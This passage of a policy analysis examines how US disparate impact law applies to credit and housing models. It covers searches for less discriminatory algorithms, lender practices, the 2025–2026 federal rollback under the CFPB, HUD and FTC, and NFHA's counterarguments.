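Whether Model 2 is legally an alternative depends on how effective an alternative must be. In 2013 HUD refused to require that an alternative be "equally effective", because many housing practices are hard to quantify. Lending regulators have at various times asked for alternatives that are "equally effective" or "approximately equally effective". Under HUD's test, a court should probably accept Model 2 unless the lender can show that the extra defaults would do it real damage. The lender might also say that it has only enough capital for 1,020 loans, in which case the fair comparison is with a version of Model 2 that has a slightly higher cutoff.

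### Who has to search

Courts have disagreed about which side must prove whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. In *Resident Advisory Board v. Rizzo*, a federal appeals court required the defendant in a housing case to show that no available alternative would have discriminated less, and another circuit followed it. Other courts put the burden on the plaintiff, as HUD did in 2013 so that neither side would have to prove a negative.

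Black and colleagues think it makes little sense to leave the search for a less discriminatory model to the plaintiff. A plaintiff may lack the data, money and expertise to build a rival model, while the company's developers try many versions anyway and could record the disparity of each one. Black and colleagues propose that a defendant should have to prove, as part of business necessity, that it made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model. The plaintiff could still win at the third step by finding one that the defendant had missed. They concede that HUD would probably have to amend its rule to adopt this proposal.

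In 2022, Akinwumi, Rice and Snigdha Sharma published *Purpose, Process and Monitoring*, NFHA's audit framework for companies, regulators and researchers. The purpose stage covers what a system is for, including where people should and should not use it. In the process stage, auditors examine the data, the model, and the model's known limitations and assumptions. They also evaluate any fairness constraint that the developers applied to the data, the training or the finished scores. The monitoring stage begins once the system is in use. If applicants start to differ from the people in the training data, the developers may need to retrain the system.

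In an August 2026 letter to Representative Maxine Waters, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) listed the framework's important elements. The first is that the selected model must be the "least discriminatory alternative" that meets the design objective, in compliance with the FHA, ECOA and other civil rights laws. The usual legal term is "less discriminatory", which is a weaker requirement. HUD's rule imposes no duty to search, and NFHA itself told HUD in February that the burden at the third step falls on the complainant. An audit standard can reasonably require more than the law does, but NFHA presents its stricter requirement as simply complying with the law.

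### What the searches have found

Finding the least discriminatory model is also mathematically hard. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) proved that deciding whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, even for a company with complete information about its applicants, which means that no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. But they also showed that, with the same information, a company can efficiently get as close as it likes to the best model. If the law ignores trivial improvements, the difficulty of finding the very best model is a weak reason not to search for a better one.

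They also tested the claim that accuracy and equality inevitably conflict. They scored a model by the share of good borrowers it approves, minus a penalty for the share of bad borrowers it approves. Suppose 90 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B would repay, with 1,000 people in each. A perfect model would score 1 and approve the groups at rates 10 points apart. The lender could close the gap by rejecting 100 good borrowers from group A. It would then approve 1,600 of the 1,700 good borrowers and score about 0.94. So any model that scores below 0.94 has, in principle, an alternative with no gap and at least as high a score. Real credit models are far from perfect. One that Gillis and colleagues audited, on different data, rejected 52.3 percent of the people who would have repaid and approved 9.6 percent of those who would not, which scores about 0.38 if both kinds of error have equal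 weight. But the proof assumes perfect knowledge of who will repay, so it does not show that a lender could build that alternative.

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search. They retrained ordinary models thousands of times with small random changes, sampled up to 100 of them, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups, and checked it on fresh data. On a dataset about who earns more than $50,000, the gap fell by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and by about 1 point for random forests, whose accuracy score also improved slightly. For logistic regression, the gap fell by 1.7 points but the accuracy score got worse. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant reduction.

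The model that looked fairest in testing often wasn't the fairest on new data. For random forests on the income data, the search picked the best of its candidates less than 40 percent of the time. A careful company will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves fairer. Black and colleagues would let a plaintiff use a rejected model as evidence, while Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing companies for considering one. A plaintiff with hindsight can also choose among models that looked identical before release, or present one so complex that it has merely memorised the old data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that an alternative should count only if one can reasonably expect it to be as accurate, and significantly less discriminatory, on new applicants.

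Gillis and colleagues used a slower but more thorough method. Their program searches linear models, which add up weighted inputs, for the one with the smallest disparity. The new model must not reject more good borrowers or approve more bad ones than the original, with half a percentage point of leeway if the original is a random forest. They ran 18 audits, using three datasets, two types of original model and three sets of lending conditions. The program found a less discriminatory model every time, and in 15 audits the improvement held up on fresh data. In one audit, among people who would have repaid, the original model rejected those with short credit histories 13.9 percentage points more often than those with long ones. The alternative cut this gap to 3.3 points. The program can also certify that no better linear model exists for a given dataset, which would help an honest defendant.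 The audits compared men with women, or short credit histories with long ones, so they do not show how much a lender could reduce a racial gap.

NFHA worked with FairPlay, a company that sells fairness software to lenders, on an experiment on race. In *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching*, Merrill, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained some models only to predict serious late payment, and others to predict it while also giving different groups similar score distributions. With data on more than three million mortgages from 2010 to 2016, the second kind of model raised the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants by "upwards of 13 percent" at similar accuracy.

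This is encouraging but weak evidence. The data contained only loans that lenders had made, so the team simulated rejections by treating the lowest-scoring sixth as declined. The borrower's debt-to-income ratio was missing from 59 percent of the records. The team allowed only a very small loss of accuracy, but it rounded the accuracy scores to the nearest 0.05, which could hide a larger loss. It called the results preliminary and recommended repeating the study with declined applications. Critics could also object that training a model to match groups' scores makes the search race-conscious.

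A lender may decline to adopt a less discriminatory model even after a search finds one. Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning, voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its underwriting model. As Black and colleagues recount, the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. It then tried every subset of the model's inputs and varied the training settings. Because Upstart's own measure of performance had a margin of uncertainty, the monitor treated any model within that margin as equivalent, and it found several that were less discriminatory. Upstart declined to adopt the approach, replying that it would unacceptably compromise accuracy. Even with Upstart's cooperation, the search took almost two years, and Upstart replaced the original model before the monitor could recommend an alternative. A plaintiff facing an uncooperative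 lender would probably do worse. Upstart still says in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* that it has prioritized the search for alternatives from the beginning. The interviews in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) suggest that lenders' methods vary widely.

### The Freddie Mac example

NFHA's main historical example of a fairer model is Loan Prospector, the automated underwriting software that Freddie Mac launched in 1995. Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn studied it in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002). The software's approval rate for Black borrowers rose from 23 percent in 1995 to 54 percent in 2000, while its predictions became more accurate. Inside Mortgage Finance summarized their conclusion as "more predictive and less discriminatory" than traditional application processing. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) lists Freddie Mac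 as the employer of Gates and Zorn, so they had an interest in the findings.

The two percentages measure how often the software accepted Black borrowers' loans. Final approval rates may have differed, because lenders could still review the other loans by hand. The percentages also don't measure disparity, which requires the approval rates for white borrowers as well. For example, if those had risen from 40 to 94 percent, the adverse impact ratio would have stayed at about 0.57.

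The figures also do not show that liability caused the change. Freddie Mac had a commercial reason to adopt a more accurate model regardless of the law, and Congress had told it in 1992 to buy more loans made to poorer borrowers. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) credits such software with making standards more flexible than the earlier manual rules, under which one major negative often ruled an applicant out. In 1995 HUD proposed requiring Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to show that no less discriminatory alternative existed, but it abandoned the idea. The class actions that Inside Mortgage Finance linked to the study were new in 2002, so they came too late to explain the rise. Fear of such suits may still have influenced Freddie Mac's developers, but showing that would take evidence of how they chose between versions. The example does support the more modest claim that a lender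 can approve many more Black borrowers without giving up accuracy. Legal pressure matters most in cases like Model 2, where the fairer model is slightly less accurate and a company may have no other reason to choose it.

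## Claims that the standard is unworkable for AI, and NFHA's replies

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order required agencies to review every rule that imposes such liability, and HUD cited it when proposing to repeal its own disparate impact test. The Education Department rescinded its standard in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the health department. In housing and credit, officials and companies also argue that the standard is unworkable, and five of their main claims apply to models.

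### Fear of unknown liability

Lenders cannot know how a new model will affect each protected group until they build and test it, and the law sets no numerical threshold to test against. A cautious lender might therefore keep its old model even if a new one would be cheaper or approve more people. When the CFPB proposed its new Regulation B in November 2025, it warned that, for this reason, creditors "may be deterred from pursuing innovative and/or cost-reducing policies". The lawyer Alan Kaplinsky welcomed the final version as a return to clarity (Kaplinsky, 2026, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*). The defences that mortgage trade groups sought from HUD in 2019 would have given lenders much of the certainty they wanted.

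NFHA's *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B) Proposed Rule* (2025) replied that regulators had applied disparate impact to credit for nearly fifty years, yet the CFPB could say only that harm "may" result and gave no concrete example. In its analysis of the final rule, the CFPB expected lower compliance costs and less legal exposure for lenders but still lacked the data to quantify either, according to the GAO, the congressional audit office.

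NFHA also pointed to support within the industry. In 2021 LendingClub, Affirm, Oportun, PayPal, Square and Varo jointly called disparate impact "a pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination", because it examines outcomes and leaves lenders free to try new data and methods. A year earlier, Upstart's head of public policy had written that disparate impact protects innovation. The National Association of Realtors, which told HUD in 2021 that the doctrine helps protect its members' business interests, asked the CFPB to reconsider. The industry is divided, but even the companies that gave their support in the 2021 joint statement found the standard unclear, and they used the statement to request guidance on how to apply it under ECOA.

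### How lenders apply the standard

*The Fair Lending Model* offers the most direct evidence on whether lenders can apply the disparate impact standard. Emily Black, Miranda Bogen, Logan Koepke, Solon Barocas, Wesley Deng and Mingwei Hsu interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators, then coded the transcripts for recurring themes. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated unit that monitors compliance.

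Lenders typically start a review by rating each model by its risk to consumers. Staff then go through the inputs, and some institutions sort these into green, yellow and red lists and forbid the red ones. The riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, usually also get a disparate impact test, often using the adverse impact ratio. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally don't have applicants' race on file, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

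If the test finds a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory model. Most do this by removing one input at a time and retraining, which one engineer called "old school" and ineffective. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

The interviews also confirm that the rules are unclear. One engineer had never seen two institutions test for bias and search for alternatives in exactly the same way. Some participants wanted the CFPB to set a number for how much loss of performance a lender should accept. Without that number, fair lending staff had to argue with modelling teams, some of which refused any loss. One vendor described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of predictive power because the original scored 0.50. The vendor pointed out that lenders may let a model's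 performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it.

This uncertainty seems to have weakened efforts against discrimination more than it held back new models. One bank lawyer's institution often skipped statistical tests on conventional credit models, partly because the law was unclear and partly because it was confident it could justify the models. The study was not designed to count models that lenders had abandoned, so it cannot rule out the effect the CFPB fears. The sample also left out small lenders, and participants may have described their own compliance work too favorably. Black and Koepke had earlier argued for a legal duty to search, so they were not neutral observers. Still, large lenders have been testing models under this standard for years, so the standard is hard to call unworkable. Uncertainty is a good reason for clearer guidance but not for repeal, especially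 since mortgage lenders still have to comply with the FHA and state law.

### Designing models by race

HUD Secretary Scott Turner called disparate impact a "pernicious legal doctrine" in a January 2026 article quoted by the National Fair Housing Alliance. The executive order treats eliminating it as necessary to avoid violating the Constitution. The CFPB argued in more detail that lenders will limit their liability by adjusting their policies until the outcomes for each group look acceptable. Under this reasoning, the adjustments would be disparate treatment because they disadvantage some people on the basis of race in order to help others.

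The strongest legal support for this view is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. By analogy, a lender that discards an accurate model because too few Black applicants pass could be liable for disparate treatment, even if it did so to avoid a disparate impact suit.

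In its letter to the CFPB, NFHA replied that credit is different because giving one person a loan does not take one away from someone else. It cited an appeals court's remark that a bank does not announce a single $51,000 loan and pick its favourite applicant. As an example, NFHA said many lenders stopped lending on row houses after fraudulent appraisals in a few areas. The policy excluded many buyers in minority neighbourhoods. When lenders dropped it under pressure from disparate impact claims, row-house buyers of every race benefited without anyone losing a loan.

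Dropping a restriction, as in that example, only adds borrowers, but replacing a model changes the ranking of applicants. The new model may therefore reject some people the old one would have approved. In the earlier comparison of two lending models, the fairer one approved 590 people in group A instead of 600. So NFHA's statement that disparate impact analysis helps some people "without disadvantaging" others is not always true of models.

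*Ricci* is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because the firefighters had already studied for and taken the exams. The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. A lender comparing models before using any of them is in a similar position, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether the lender may choose among them by their measured racial disparities.

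Fear of disparate treatment claims has made lenders keep race away from the people who build models. Many participants in *The Fair Lending Model* described a strict separation in which only a second team may see demographic data. One engineer said that developers were told to change a model without seeing the analysis that showed what was wrong with it. Another institution gives developers an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out demographic information indirectly. There are exceptions, including an engineer who had used a more powerful debiasing method based on adversarial networks. But on the whole these lenders responded to the disparate treatment and disparate impact doctrines by using weaker methods, and there is little sign in the interviews that the disparate impact standard pushed them into racial balancing.

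### Pricing by risk

Insurers set premiums by expected losses. If roof age or claims history predicts losses and also differs between racial groups, accurate premiums will differ, on average, between those groups. Insurers argue that the disparate impact test exposes every such factor to a lawsuit, and that state law often requires them to charge the same price to customers with the same risk. An insurer that does not know its customers' race also cannot easily check its prices for disparities in advance.

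Courts have taken these objections seriously but have not accepted them as a reason to exempt insurers. In 2014 a federal judge in Illinois ruled that HUD had not adequately answered the insurers' comments on its 2013 rule and sent the matter back to the department. HUD published supplementary answers in 2016. In 2023 a federal judge in Washington, D.C. rejected a challenge to the rule by the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies.

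The claim is weak as an argument against the whole test, because an insurer or lender can defend a price at the second step by showing that it reflects risk. In car lending, another of NFHA's examples, a lender sets a base rate from the borrower's credit risk, and the dealer then adds a markup at its discretion. Studies found that some dealers charged women and people of color more than others with the same credit profiles. A disparate impact claim can challenge the markup without challenging the base rate. Some changes that reduce disparities also make pricing more accurate. A lender that counts taxable and untaxed income equally will underestimate what a pensioner can afford to repay, and adjusting for tax corrects this while reducing a disparity by age.

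NFHA's argument is weaker for factors that predict risk because of past discrimination. NFHA objects that a lender's model may raise the price of a mortgage for people because they have used payday loans, even if they repaid them. If payday borrowing predicts default, the lender has a good defence, and NFHA would need an alternative model that works about as well. The test would often leave such a disparity in place, so it hardly forbids pricing by risk.

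A disparity also does not show who is being overcharged relative to risk. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited an online lender by comparing the returns on its loans across groups. Loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women, which suggests that the algorithm favoured Black borrowers and men. Adding race and gender to the risk model could correct these errors, but it would violate fair lending law's ban on disparate treatment, which the executive order's supporters want to keep.

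### Accuracy and deception

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, made a new argument in a proposed policy statement. It said that AI companies market their systems as distilling human knowledge to serve the user's aims, that users accept more than 90 percent of outputs without checking them, and that users therefore expect accuracy. Under this argument, a company that steers outputs to comply with a state law against algorithmic bias defeats that expectation, and may be deceiving its users unless it prominently discloses the change. The FTC, whose main target was Colorado, concluded that such state laws conflict with the federal ban on deception and must give way.

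In a letter of 31 July, NFHA (2026) criticized the 90 percent figure, which came from a study by the AI company Anthropic. The study covered one system for one week and could detect only the checks that users made within the conversation. Someone who tested the output elsewhere or showed it to a colleague would have counted as not checking. NFHA also noted that the FTC had taken action against companies for exaggerating the accuracy of their AI products, and argued that it could therefore hardly treat such marketing as sound evidence of what users expect.

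NFHA's claim that people expect AI systems to correct for bias is less well supported. It cites a poll in which 75 percent of adults supported making companies prove that systems used for jobs, loans and housing do not discriminate. This shows what people want the law to require, but it is little evidence of what they think the systems do now. In another poll that NFHA cites, only 37 percent of Americans trusted AI systems not to discriminate, which suggests that many people expect biased outputs.

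A simpler problem with applying the FTC's theory to lending and housing is that the user of a credit model is the lender, which knows what it is getting when it asks for a model with a smaller disparity. Rejected applicants don't receive the score as advice, as a chatbot's user would. The premise that reducing bias means suppressing accuracy is also doubtful in lending. The old Regulation B required an alternative to meet the lender's need "as well" as the original, and experiments often find fairer models with little loss of accuracy. The Digital Chamber, an industry group, also rejected the FTC's premise. A vendor that promised the most accurate model available and secretly supplied a less accurate one might well be deceptive, but the deception would lie in the false promise, and addressing it does not require overriding state civil rights law.

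On that last point, NFHA relies on *Gardner v. StarKist* (2019), in which a federal court in California said that state laws on deceptive practices remain in force unless they conflict with an express FTC rule. The policy statement the FTC issued in August is not such a rule, and the agency will have to persuade a court before it can displace a state law on this theory.

### Models bought from vendors

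The last claim, which also motivated HUD's abandoned 2019 defence for third-party models, is most persuasive when applied to small landlords. A landlord who lets 20 flats has too few applicants to measure a disparity, while the vendor of the screening score has data from many landlords.

NFHA's reply is stronger for banks. It told the CFPB that financial institutions know how to test for disparate impact because they already test their models for accuracy and credit risk. NFHA cites 2011 federal guidance instructing banks to validate the models they buy as well as those they build. Small landlords have no comparable staff or regulator, so this reply does not apply to them.

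Immunity for users could leave applicants with nobody to sue if a court also clears the vendor, as in the CoreLogic case. Credit has a similar gap because, as *The Fair Lending Model* notes, fair lending regulation covers lenders but not the vendors of credit scores. The user also makes its own decisions, such as where to set the cutoff, and a high cutoff can create a disparity no matter which company built the score. The landlord's difficulty is a good reason to make vendors liable too, but not to release the landlord from liability.

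### The law in December 2026

HUD had not issued a final repeal of its three-step test by early December 2026. It says the repeal would not change anyone's rights or obligations, but its other actions suggest a broader aim. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, HUD told staff in a September 2025 memo to prioritize openly discriminatory conduct over "tenuous theories". HUD has also told the state and local agencies it funds not to issue findings of disparate impact, and barred non-profits from using its grants to bring such claims. The state and local agencies handled 6,758 complaints in 2024, far more than HUD did.

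The CFPB has gone further with its rule of 22 April 2026, in force since 21 July, which removes disparate impact from Regulation B on the ground that ECOA does not authorise it. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency adopted its proposal unchanged after roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. NFHA analysed 702 comment letters and found 93 to 96 percent opposed. These counts show that the change was unpopular among commenters, who may not represent the public because people choose whether to comment and advocacy groups often encourage them to. The counts also do not establish what Congress meant when it passed ECOA in 1974.

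NFHA sued the CFPB over the rule on 27 May, and a second suit followed on 29 October. The dispute over the statute is fairly close. The CFPB argues that ECOA lacks phrases such as "otherwise make unavailable", on which the Supreme Court relied in *Inclusive Communities*. NFHA answers that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, the phrase the Court had used in *Griggs* three years before Congress passed the Act. It argues by analogy that a person who separates a banana from an orange by shape has also separated them by colour. The analogy is strained, because most people would say the fruit was sorted on the basis of shape alone.

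The legislative history is stronger evidence for NFHA. In a report on the 1976 amendments, a Senate committee said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. Congress also limited punitive damages in a way that makes most sense if some violations are unintentional. NFHA counts at least 18 court decisions that recognise disparate impact under ECOA, but several of the appeals courts it cites assumed that ECOA covers it without deciding the question. Judges who give little weight to committee reports could side with the CFPB. Greenberg Traurig also considers it unclear whether courts will accept the new reading, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). In the meantime, ECOA protects lenders that rely on a CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

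Mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims because the FHA covers home loans separately from ECOA, and neither the CFPB's rule nor a repeal by HUD can overturn *Inclusive Communities*. A rejected mortgage applicant can sue in federal court within two years without going through HUD first. The FHA generally does not cover credit cards, so a federal disparate impact claim over a rejected card application would depend on ECOA.

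State law can fill some of that gap. NFHA lists court decisions that recognise disparate impact claims under the laws of New York, New Jersey, Ohio and Minnesota, as well as a Montana regulation. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that their offices will continue to enforce them (NFHA, 2026).

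Lawsuits may be a poor substitute for the supervision that lenders have lost. Participants in *The Fair Lending Model* said that routine examinations by regulators, more than private suits, had led them to test their models and search for fairer ones. Even before it changed Regulation B, the CFPB had said it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. A lender can still be liable for a mortgage model's disparate impact while facing much less pressure to look for it.
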